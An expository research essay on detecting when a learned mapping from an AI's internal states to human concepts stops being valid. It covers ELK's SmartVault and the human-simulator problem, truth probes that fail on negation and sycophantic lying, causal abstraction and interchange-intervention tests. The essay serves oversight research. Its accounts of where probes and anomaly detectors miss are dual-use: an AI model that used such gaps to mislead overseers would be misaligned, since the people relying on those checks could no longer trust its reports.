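# Detecting when an AI's translation of a human concept no longer applies

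## What a human-AI concept mapping is, and why it needs a check

A concept mapping is a function that takes a state of an AI's model of the world and returns the value of a human concept in that state, such as "the diamond is safe" or "this person is happy". People need these mappings because they judge plans and outcomes using human concepts, while an AI may store the relevant information in variables that no person has ever used. Engineers usually build a mapping from examples. It can be right on every example but wrong on a new kind of state, and its output alone doesn't show whether an answer is right. Researchers have therefore looked for checks, which are procedures that estimate whether the mapping still works in a new state.

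The AI's side of the mapping is its world model, a term without an agreed meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from one state to the next, given finite computing power. The paper's account of hidden state is relevant to concept mappings. A camera shows only part of a room, so a system that predicts the room well has to keep an internal estimate of the rest and update it as new frames arrive.

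The level of detail in that estimate varies. The Shanghai team describe a range from compact, high-level summaries to fine-grained physical dynamics, with every practical system somewhere in between. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* compares two predictors of camera footage. One treats a diamond as a basic object whose properties stay the same over time. The other uses a detailed physics in which photons reflect off stable patterns of atoms, and a diamond is one such pattern. This second predictor is much more detailed than a person's picture of the scene, so "the diamond is on its pedestal" covers an enormous number of its states, and it need not have a variable labelled "diamond".

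### The diamond in the vault

The usual example is the SmartVault, a vault that an AI protects, described in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The vault has many sensors and actuators. Given the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, a predictor generates the footage the camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage would get a good rating.

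Many of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to rely on the footage alone. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake or tampers with the camera, the footage looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe. More cameras would help for a while, though the three authors expect them to fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber will tamper with it, then its internal variables must somehow reflect the tampering, even though people can't see it in the footage.

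In a simple example, the AI and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The AI's net has one variable for each position (x, y, z), recording what occupies it. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The mapping searches the AI's position variables for the diamond and returns the human value that covers those coordinates. "The diamond is safe" holds if that value is "inside the SmartVault". The mapping does not use the camera footage, so doctoring the footage does not affect its answer.

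This is an easy case. Christiano and his co-authors think a clean difference in physics is a helpful picture but not a very likely one. An AI might also have a coarser model than people do, such as one that predicts society from principles about memes without representing anyone's individual beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, where the AI's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of anything people recognise. Engineers could not then write the translation by hand and would have to learn it from data.

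### Learning the mapping from labelled cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, formalised what a learned mapping has to achieve, with a robot vacuum cleaner as their illustration. There are two routes from the real living room to the robot's position on a floor plan. On the human route, a function φ assigns a floor-plan position directly to the state of the room, w. On the network's route, a camera α observes the room, the network computes an internal state f₁ from the image, and a function g translates that state into a position. The translation succeeds when the routes agree:

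φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here g is the concept mapping. Li and colleagues call the floor plan a "world model", whereas the Shanghai team uses that term for the internal simulator. Li and colleagues require g to be simple, for example linear, because a sufficiently complicated g could do the computation itself and reveal nothing about the network. They also accept that real networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly. A mapping's validity region is the set of states on which it holds, to a stated tolerance and for a stated set of interventions.

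The most common way to learn g is to train a probe. While a neural network processes an input it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from them. The history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with Alain and Bengio, who read image categories from the activations of two image-recognition networks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used the same method to read whether a sentence is true. They fed sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." to language models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded 4,096 activations at the final full stop in each of the model's 32 layers. For each layer they subtracted the average over the training sentences, which leaves a vector h, and fitted a weight vector w so that

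p(true) = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

comes out high for true sentences and low for false ones.

Researchers usually grade such a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a truth probe, this is the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0. From layer 4 onwards, the probes of Poulis and colleagues were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the kind they were trained on. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 fell to about 0, meaning the probes scored false sentences above true ones. In those layers, the probes had mostly learned a direction in the activations that tracks truth in affirmative sentences and its opposite in negated ones. Probes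 from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Testing only on affirmative sentences would not have revealed this difference between layers.

Probes can also fail under larger changes than negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind, and the probes worked well on the other kinds too. But they scored only around 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to match what the user believes. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the network encoded a general notion of truth that the narrower probes had missed. Training such a probe, however, requires knowing that the domain where the old probe fails exists and having labelled examples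 from it.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that estimate whether a model's own answers are correct. The probes did well when training and test data came from the same distribution. But the relation between activations and correctness changed between distributions, so a probe fitted to one distribution misjudged correctness on another. Such failures can occur on ordinary inputs. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes on Google's Gemini models struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

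Suppose people label only the vault cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two functions that fit those labels equally well. The direct translator looks up the diamond's position in the AI's model, as above. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Because the person is right in every labelled case, the two functions give identical answers there, and the labels can't determine which one training produces. Their answers differ when a robber makes the footage misleading. If the labels contain human mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

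Collecting harder examples would defeat the human simulator as first described, but not a function that reasons as well as possible with the ideas people already have. To create these examples, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write labels based on what really happened. The second function would detect any trick that this person could devise, but would still miss an attack that exploited some fact about transistors unknown to human science.

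Christiano and colleagues present this as a worst case and do not claim that training would find the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center even expects the direct translator to be easy enough to learn in small toy worlds. The argument shows that we cannot tell from labels which of the two a model has learned, but it leaves open how often a learned mapping goes wrong. The probe experiments provide some evidence that this happens in practice. Mappings for a concept as basic as truth failed in ordinary language models under changes that a person would hardly notice.

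### Early statements of the problem

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" first among its eight research topics. The problem is how to build a system that detects when its training data do not settle a case and then asks the user. The paper takes the name from a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, and notes that Amodei and colleagues had treated nearly the same problem as robustness to distributional change. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, approached the problem by studying how concepts stop working as a model of the world changes. He calls this model splintering and explains it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues focused on how to get information out of a model that already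 has it.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

If no one can guarantee that a mapping works everywhere, the next best thing is to detect when it has stopped working. A check does this with a score, a threshold and an action. It gives each state a score, which is higher when the state looks more suspect, and flags the state if the score is above the threshold. The most common action is abstention, where the system doesn't apply the mapping and passes the case on, usually to a human. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes two other options, filtering out the flagged episode or investigating it more deeply.

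A check can miss an invalid state or raise a false alarm on a valid one. Raising the threshold for flagging a state reduces false alarms but increases misses. AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random anomalous case gets a higher score than a random normal one. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't account for how rare anomalous cases are.

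When invalid states are rare, even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the mapping is invalid in 100 of 1,000,000 states, and that a detector catches 99% of invalid states and raises a false alarm on 1% of valid ones. It flags 99 invalid states and 9,999 valid ones, so just under 1% of its flags are correct. Yet its AUROC is at least 0.98, which most papers would report as excellent. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten thousand.

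Whether this makes the detector useless depends on what a flag triggers. A human who reviews every flag has to check about 10,000 cases instead of a million, and invalid states are nearly a hundred times as common among them. At five minutes each, that is still about 840 hours of work to find 99 bad cases. If every flag shuts the vault down, the detector is unusable. The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 1%. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. Those prompts are hard cases by design, so the rate on ordinary traffic would presumably be lower.

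The figure of 100 also assumes that nothing in the system favours invalid states. In the vault, the search procedure picks actions whose predicted footage looks good, and footage from a doctored camera can look perfect. Invalid states could then be far more common than one in ten thousand, and the single miss could be the plan that the search selects.

Researchers have built the score in three main ways. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether the new state looks like a draw from the same distribution as the training data. Uncertainty estimation checks whether the evidence so far is enough to determine the concept's value in this state. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the model produced its output by the same internal mechanism as on trusted data, for example whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

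## The region in which a mapping is valid

All three kinds of check estimate whether a state lies inside the region where the mapping is valid, so judging them requires a definition of that region that does not depend on any check. Causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a coarse one, provides such a definition. The relation holds when intervening in the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the coarse model.

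### Intervening and translating

A causal model consists of variables and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of the others. An intervention overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. In the vault, the detailed model L is the AI's network of position variables. The coarse model H is the person's network, with its variable for the diamond's location. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as

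τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Solve gives the values of all the variables after the mechanisms have run. τ extends the concept mapping to every variable in the person's model. ω matches each intervention i on the AI's model with an intervention on the person's model, and the equation has to hold for every i that ω covers.

Suppose the person's network has one variable for the diamond's location today and another for its location tomorrow. The intervention i moves the diamond's atoms from the pedestal to a robber's pack. On the left side of the equation, the AI's model predicts where the atoms will be tomorrow, and τ translates those coordinates into a value in the person's network, perhaps "out of the country". On the right side, ω(i) sets today's location to "inside a robber's pack", and the person's rule about what robbers do gives tomorrow's location. The mapping passes this test if the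 two values agree.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's equation compares two readings of an undisturbed state. Adding interventions makes the test harder, but people use concept mappings to judge plans, which change the state. A mapping that reads the diamond's location from a by-product, such as the glint in the predicted image, could be right in every undisturbed state and go wrong as soon as somebody replaces the diamond with something shiny.

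The equation can fail even when τ translates every state correctly. If the person believes that a locked door keeps robbers out, but the AI's model includes a way in through the roof, the two routes give different answers for tomorrow because the person's rule is wrong. Under this definition, such a state lies outside the region. That seems right for judging plans, since a person who reasoned from the translated state would reach a false conclusion. But it makes the region depend on the quality of the person's model as well as on the translation.

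Both τ and ω can be partial functions, meaning they may be undefined for some inputs. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an interpretation as a partial mapping from a model's variables and states to human-friendly concepts, because most internal states will have no human meaning. In the vault, a thief might cut the diamond in two and hide the halves in different cities, and the person's network may have no value for that. Geiger and colleagues treat the equation as false in such a case, though they mention that these states could instead be mapped to a special "undefined" value. The alternative seems better for a check, because it distinguishes a wrong answer from a question that does not apply.

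Geiger and colleagues also show that any mapping that assigns groups of detailed variables to coarse ones can be split into three operations. The first drops variables, such as those describing photons. The second merges many variables into one, as when thousands of position variables become a single location. The third merges values, so that every coordinate inside the building becomes "inside the SmartVault". Each operation discards information, and the abstraction can fail if the coarse model depends on that information. In one of their examples, X is 0 and Y is always X + 2, so Y is 2. The translation gives both possible values of X the same name but keeps 2 and 3 apart as values of Y. The coarse model then allows Y to be either 2 or 3, while the detailed model allows only 2. The same thing would happen in the vault if the translation had one name for real and fake diamonds, while the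 person's model also had a variable for the price a jeweller would pay.

### Adding a tolerance

Exact equality is too strict for real networks, so Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version. The researcher chooses a probability distribution over the interventions, a function that compares the two sides of the equation, and a statistic, usually the average, that combines the comparisons into one number. The abstraction is approximately correct if that number meets a cutoff η.

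The average difference does not show where a mapping works and where it fails. In another of their examples, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the translation keeps only the last digit of each number. Adding and then translating gives the last digit of the sum, while translating and then adding gives the sum of the last digits. The two results are the same when the last digits add up to less than 10, which happens for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. For the other 45 pairs they differ by 10, and the mapping is useless there. The average difference is 4.5, although no pair of numbers produces that difference. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest difference instead of the average. It would show that something is badly wrong here, but it would not show which pairs are affected.

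To find out where, one needs to apply the test state by state. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the equation with an explicit input b and a function δ that translates inputs. Adding a distance d, a tolerance ε and a chosen set I of interventions gives a definition of the validity region:

V(I, ε) = { b : d( τ(Lᵢ(b)), H_ω(i)(δ(b)) ) ≤ ε for every i in I }

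The region contains every state in which the two routes agree to within ε for every chosen intervention. In a deterministic network, the input determines the internal state, so a region of inputs also defines a region of states.

Adding interventions to I shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the diamond is on its pedestal and the footage is accurate. If I contains only the intervention that changes nothing, the human simulator gives the right answer, so this state is in its region. Now add an intervention that replaces the diamond with a good fake. The footage looks the same, so the human simulator still returns "inside the SmartVault", while the person's network, with the diamond removed, returns something else. The state is therefore no longer in the region. The direct translator, which looks up the diamond's position, passes both tests. But running the second test requires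 knowing which change to the AI's internal variables amounts to stealing the diamond, and nobody knows this in the cases that matter most.

Researchers also disagree about how much the two models should have in common. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) note that the field has several closely related notions of causal abstraction and no consensus on which suits which situation. The usual notion only requires the models to agree on the results of interventions, but Lorenz and Tull add a stricter one in which each mechanism of the coarse model must also match its own part of the detailed model. The stricter notion can only rule out mappings that the usual one accepts, so a claim that a mapping is valid is incomplete unless it names the notion, the interventions and the tolerance.

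### Interchange interventions

Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to test. An engineer can set a network's activations to any numbers, but the network would never produce most of those settings on its own, and it is unclear what value of the human concept should correspond to them. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using activations the network produced on another input.

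The researcher picks a base input and a source input, runs the network on the source, and records the activations at the place thought to hold the concept. They then run the network on the base, replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and complete the run. The same swap in the coarse model gives a predicted output, and the test passes if the network's output matches this prediction.

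Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One coarse model checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". Suppose the source is any input whose first pair doesn't match. If we replace the base's result for the first pair with the source's, the coarse model has two non-matching results and answers "true". If the chosen neurons hold the result for the first pair, overwriting them with their values from the source should also flip the network's output from "false" to "true".

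The source input also determines the meaning of the swapped activations, which is whatever the coarse model computes on that input. Geiger and colleagues leave the mapping undefined for activations that no input produces. They also note that this construction fails when two inputs produce the same activations but the coarse model gives them different values, because no mapping from that place in the network can be right for both.

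Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction. If every input serves as its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, so any information beyond ordinary accuracy comes from swaps between different inputs.

Networks often spread a concept over many neurons that also have other functions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles this by learning a rotation of the activations that puts the concept in a few coordinates. To make a swap, DAS rotates both sets of activations, exchanges those coordinates and rotates back. Training changes only the rotation, not the network or the coarse model.

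An experiment on handwritten digits shows how much IIA depends on the choice of swaps. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) took a small network that reads digits with over 98% accuracy and simplified it by keeping the 256 of 512 units in one layer whose activations varied most. Each test swapped a random subset of the kept units between two images and compared the answers of the full and simplified networks. The answers agreed in an estimated 68.9% of tests when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, and in 99.0% when only that chance was lowered to 10%. For a more heavily simplified version, which kept 64 units and replaced the others with learned approximations, the same change raised agreement from 46.2% to 92.9%. Which test is more relevant depends on how the network is used. Small swaps produce activations close to those of a real image, while large swaps mix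 two images into a state the network may never reach by itself, so small swaps might be more relevant for a network left alone. Large swaps are probably more relevant for an AI that people are steering into new situations.

### Regions as groups of interchangeable inputs

If 70% of swaps succeed, we can't tell from that number alone whether the coarse model is mostly right or could be completely misleading, a question Pîslar and colleagues raise. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, examine the individual swaps to find where the mapping works. They draw a graph in which every input is a node, and join two inputs with an edge if the swap succeeds in both directions, with each input serving once as source and once as base. A set of inputs on which the mapping holds perfectly is then a clique, a set of nodes where every pair has an edge.

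This changes what it means for a state to be valid. In the definition of V(I, ε) above, the interventions were fixed in advance, so one could test each state separately. With interchange interventions, the interventions come from the other states in the region. An input is always interchangeable with itself, provided the network answers it correctly, so by itself it forms a clique of size one. It can pass with one partner and fail with another, and adding a single input to a valid region can make the region invalid. Validity is therefore a property of sets of states. Whether a new state is "inside" has no answer until somebody names the set of states with which it has to be interchangeable. (Detectors trained on trusted data make this choice when somebody selects the data.)

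Li, Tan and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure with four steps.

1. Choose a task that the network does reliably and keep only the inputs it gets right, so that a failed swap points to a bad mapping and not to a network that can't do the task.
2. Find a place in the network that may hold the concept, for instance with DAS, and measure the IIA there. The remaining steps are for scores in the middle, well above chance and well short of perfect.
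3. Test the pairs, build the graph and extract the largest dense regions. Finding the largest clique is computationally intractable in general, and a few failed swaps can break up an otherwise coherent region. The search therefore starts from the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding inputs for as long as at least 98% of the pairs inside the region pass.
4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's properties, or from the network's activations, whether the input belongs to the region.

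The first experiment used a synthetic logic task. Each input contains six symbols, t₀ to t₅, which determine three true-or-false facts: o₁ (t₂ and t₄ differ), o₂ (t₀ and t₅ differ) and o₃ (t₁ and t₃ are the same). The correct output is (o₁∧o₂)∨o₃, which is true if o₁ and o₂ both hold or if o₃ does. After fine-tuning, GPT-2-small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, got 99.7% of the answers right. Li, Tan and colleagues deliberately started with a crude coarse model whose only variable was the output. Using DAS, they found one place in the seventh layer where this variable seemed to be partly present, with an IIA of about 0.78.

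In the graph, inputs in the main region mostly had o₁∧o₂ false, which makes the output equal to o₃, while inputs in the other group mostly had o₁∧o₂ true. Swaps usually worked within each group and often failed between them, which suggests that this place in the network held o₃ and not the full output. When the researchers repeated the procedure on o₁∧o₂, they recovered the rest of the structure. They concluded that the network computes (o₁∧o₂)∨o₃ and not (o₁∨o₃)∧(o₂∨o₃), which gives the same answer on every input. Interventions could distinguish the two formulas here, although no number of labelled examples could have. Telling a direct translator from a human simulator is a larger version of the same problem.

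### A worked example with overlapping regions

The logic task is simple enough that we can calculate what the graph should look like if this explanation is exactly right. The calculation below, which does not come from Li, Tan and colleagues, assumes that o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each true half the time, and that the place in question holds only o₃.

Swapping a source's activations into a base then gives the network the source's o₃ and leaves it with the base's o₁∧o₂. The crude coarse model predicts the source's full output, which is wrong only when the source's o₃ is false and o₁∧o₂ differs between source and base. The first condition has probability 1/2. Since o₁∧o₂ is true a quarter of the time, the second has probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The failure rate is therefore 3/16, and the predicted IIA is 13/16, or about 0.81. The measured IIA is 0.78, and the small gap would be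 expected if the place holds o₃ imperfectly.

Two inputs share an edge only if both directions succeed, which happens when the inputs have the same value of o₁∧o₂ or when o₃ is true in both. Three sets of inputs are cliques that no further input can join.

| Region | Share of all inputs | Output inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| o₁∧o₂ false | 3/4 | varies with o₃ |
| o₁∧o₂ true | 1/4 | always true |
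| o₃ true | 1/2 | always true |

The third region overlaps both of the others. An input with o₁∧o₂ false and o₃ true belongs to the first and the third, and whether it is interchangeable with some new input can depend on which of those two regions is used. So this mapping has no single validity region, and size is a poor reason to prefer one region to another. The best-connected inputs in this graph are exactly those in the overlap of the first and third regions. A greedy search that starts there can grow into either region, depending on the order in which it meets equally good candidates.

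A worse problem is that the output never changes in two of the three regions, as the last column of the table shows. Every swap succeeds there because the correct prediction is always "true", so success is no evidence that the mapping tracks the output. Suppose the mapping instead uses a place in the network that holds nothing relevant. A swap there leaves the base's output unchanged, so the coarse model's prediction is right whenever source and base have the same output. This gives an IIA of 34/64, about 0.53, and two perfect cliques. One clique contains all the inputs with a true output, which is 5/8 of the total, so a useless mapping can have a larger "valid" region than two of the three above. A region only supports a mapping if the concept takes different values inside it, so in the vault example a region in which the diamond is always safe shows very little.

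The 98% threshold causes a milder problem. Starting from the first region, a search with that threshold could add inputs in which both o₁∧o₂ and o₃ are true, amounting to about 1.6% of the total. Each of these inputs fails with half of the region's other members, but the region can still pass because the threshold applies to the average. A very rare bad state could easily get in this way.

### Two tests on larger language models

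In their second experiment, Li, Tan and colleagues studied how a model keeps track of who did what. Each prompt lists ten events of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and ends with a question about who filled one of the containers. They hypothesized that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about two billion parameters, finds the answer using one internal variable, the relevant event's position in the list. They took 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly and swapped activations at the last position of the prompt between every pair, about 262,000 swaps in total. Only 24% of the pairs passed in both directions.

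The hypothesis held for questions about the first three events and the last one, and failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting accuracy at each position, but the graph revealed it without anyone looking for it. A classifier that knew only the position of the event selected a region with 90% IIA, in which 81% of pairs passed. A classifier that used internal features did better, with 98% IIA and 97% of pairs passing. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. This result is the most convincing of the three because the position and the correct answer both vary inside the region, so the swaps could have produced wrong answers. However, the region covers only about four prompts in ten if the questions are spread evenly over the ten events.

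In the third experiment, on facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used a version of DAS designed to isolate the language spoken in a city from other attributes, such as country and time zone. The resulting mapping had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. The graph contained two dense regions, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other cities were loosely connected, and the mapping rarely worked for them.

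The 98% does little to support even a local version of the mapping, because language is constant within each language group. If source and base are both English-speaking cities, the coarse model predicts "English" before and after the swap, so a mapping that carried no information about language could pass. Li, Tan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the mapping separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general.

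The classifiers in the fourth step come closest to a check on whether the mapping applies, since they estimate whether a new input lies inside the region without running any swaps. Scoring a swap requires knowing the coarse model's output for the new input, which the mapping is supposed to provide in deployment. The language classifier put 90% of inputs in the right group, and the classifiers for the logic task also did well on unseen inputs.

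All of these tests used unseen inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. The researchers generated the prompts about containers from a single template, with twenty names, twenty containers and twenty liquids, and set aside a fifth of the prompts for testing. They didn't try a list of fifteen events or a differently worded question. The results therefore show that a classifier can learn the boundary where somebody has already mapped it, but not that it would notice a new kind of state. The classifier is also a learned mapping, with limits of its own.

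### Coverage against faithfulness

Researchers can make a mapping look more faithful by claiming that it explains fewer inputs. Pîslar and colleagues measure this trade-off with faithfulness, which is IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs that the hypothesis explains. Strength excludes inputs assigned to a trivial model, in which the input leads to the output by some unspecified process. The trivial model is always perfectly faithful, so assigning every input to it would give full faithfulness and zero strength. Strength is in effect the share of inputs that a validity region covers.

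Their method uses several coarse models, each to explain the inputs it fits. The researchers were motivated by a task in which GPT-2-small adds three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to the fourth layer, they could locate each number separately. By the eleventh, only the complete sum remained. In the layers between, every hypothesis about which two numbers the network had added first was only partly accurate, which suggested that at a given layer the network is at different stages of the sum for different inputs.

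In a second task, the network evaluates short logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required 100% faithfulness, a single coarse model covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%. At 80% faithfulness, every model, single or combined, covered all of the inputs.

Relaxing the tolerance from 100% to 80% can expand the validity region from half the inputs to all of them without any change to the network. At 80%, rival hypotheses about what the network computes also become indistinguishable, because they all cover every input. So a tolerance loose enough to include every state may be too loose to show which mapping is right. The combined models avoid some of this by giving each of several mappings its own region, but someone must then decide which mapping applies to a new state, which is the original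 problem.

Asiaee addresses a different weakness, which is statistical. Researchers usually run a few thousand swaps and report one number. They often look at the results as they come in, stop when the number looks good, or concentrate on cases where they suspect a failure, any of which can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee's method first requires the researcher to declare the distributions of inputs and interventions over which fidelity is averaged. It then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true value, however often the researcher looks and whenever they stop.

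The method also lets the researcher search for failures by drawing some tests from the declared distribution and the rest from wherever failures seem likely, then weighting each result to correct for the difference. In one case where fidelity was already high, this search roughly doubled the number of tests needed. That number also depends on the type of interval. For the simplified digit network with gentle swaps, Asiaee certified a fidelity of at least 90% after 64 tests with intervals that adapt to the variance of the results, compared with 1,141 tests with a simpler kind.

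The researcher gets a guarantee about an average over the declared distributions. Asiaee states that the method does not establish whether the chosen metric is right or whether the coarse model captures the causal structure. It also doesn't locate the failures, which could be the very states that a search for good-looking footage picks out. By the standard binomial calculation, ruling out a failure rate above one in ten thousand with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result holds only for states drawn in the same way as the tests.

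A researcher could combine the two approaches by finding a region with the graph and then using Asiaee's intervals to certify the IIA inside it, as long as the certification uses pairs that weren't used in the search. Because the search picks out the part of the data where the mapping looks best, an interval computed on the same pairs would be too optimistic.

### What stands in for the human's model

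In all these experiments, the coarse model H is a researcher's written hypothesis that stands in for the human's model of the world. This is harmless for pairs of shapes or logical formulas, because everyone agrees on how the task works and a computer can score every swap. For "this person is happy", there is no agreed set of variables and no rule for what follows when one changes. People's models of such things are partly implicit, and two people may disagree about them. The equation defines a region once somebody supplies H, but the experiments don't show how to obtain H or whose H to use.

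The evidence also comes from a small range of systems. The networks run from a three-layer digit reader to a language model with eight billion parameters, and the tasks have short inputs and definite answers. Atticus Geiger co-wrote the general theory, the graph method and the work on combined models, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Li, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method must start from a task and a candidate mapping, and that most of their hypotheses had a single variable. They expect that approximation errors may add up when several variables interact, which could make large regions with a high IIA hard to find. "The diamond is safe" probably depends on several such variables, including where the diamond is, whether it is genuine and who can reach it.

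## Unfamiliar, ambiguous and indeterminate states

The phrase "outside the region" can mean four things. A state is unfamiliar if it is unlike the training cases, and invalid if the mapping returns the wrong value there. It is ambiguous if the training examples fit several concepts that disagree about it. It is indeterminate if the human concept itself has no settled answer for it. The validity region is defined in terms of invalidity, but engineers can rarely measure that directly, so they measure something else and rely on its being correlated with invalidity.

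### Unfamiliar and invalid states

Suppose a mapping for "the diamond is safe" relies on the camera footage, as the human simulator does, and was trained on a year of ordinary nights and unsophisticated burglaries. We can call the mapping valid in a state if it returns the right value there, ignoring interventions for simplicity.

| | The mapping is right | The mapping is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar footage | On an ordinary night the diamond is on its pedestal, and the mapping returns "safe". | A thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake. The footage looks like any other night's, and the mapping returns "safe". |
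| Unfamiliar footage | A power cut turns on the red emergency lights for the first time. The diamond is in plain view, and the mapping returns "safe". | An earthquake tips the camera over, so it films the floor. The diamond hasn't moved, but the mapping returns "stolen". |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar footage would flag the power cut and the earthquake, while a perfect detector of invalid states would flag the fake and the earthquake. Suppose that out of 1,000 states, 900 are like the ordinary night, 80 are like the power cut, 10 are like the fake and 10 are like the earthquake. The unfamiliarity detector flags 90 states, including 80 where the mapping is right, and misses half of the invalid states. Its AUROC for detecting invalid states is about 0.71 (counting ties as half). The invalidity detector has an AUROC of about 0.55 for detecting unfamiliar footage, which is not much better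 than guessing.

These numbers are invented, and the real proportions would have to be measured. If every invalid state were also unfamiliar, an unfamiliarity detector would catch them all, though it could still raise false alarms. That condition could roughly hold for a system that encounters new situations by accident. It is less likely to hold in the vault, because the search for good-looking footage will mostly turn up familiar footage.

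Familiarity also depends on what one compares. The fake diamond produces familiar footage, but the predictor's internal state may be unlike any state from training, since it has to represent a piece of glass on the pedestal. A detector that compares internal states might catch the fake, but it might also flag harmless changes that the camera doesn't show, including new but legitimate ways of guarding the diamond. Some invalid states are familiar by any measure. In the earlier example of adding two numbers and keeping only the last digit, the mapping fails for 7 and 8, which are ordinary inputs.

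### Ambiguity and the tank classifier

The standard illustration of ambiguity is a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest, and it did very well. Then somebody noticed that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on sunny days and all the empty pictures on cloudy days. The network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. "Contains a tank" and "was taken in sunshine" fit every training photo equally well, but they give different answers for a photo of a tank under clouds. Such a photo isn't very unfamiliar, since the training set contains plenty of tanks and plenty of clouds, though never together.

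The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to the early 1990s, and they differ on nearly everything, including the decade, the army, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and whether the network relied on brightness, shadows or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a primary source. Taylor and colleagues describe a network distinguishing Soviet from American tanks and credit a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the Dreyfuses describe woods with and without tanks, and they call the story a "legend".

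The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, an online discussion of the parable, Fredkin recalls a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. Afterwards he suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't claim that anyone confirmed this. The best candidate for that system is one that Laveen Kanal and a colleague built in the early 1960s, and its preprocessing removed absolute brightness from the images. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Because of that secrecy, nobody can quite rule the story out, and it also helps explain how people came to treat Fredkin's suggestion as fact without anyone correcting them.

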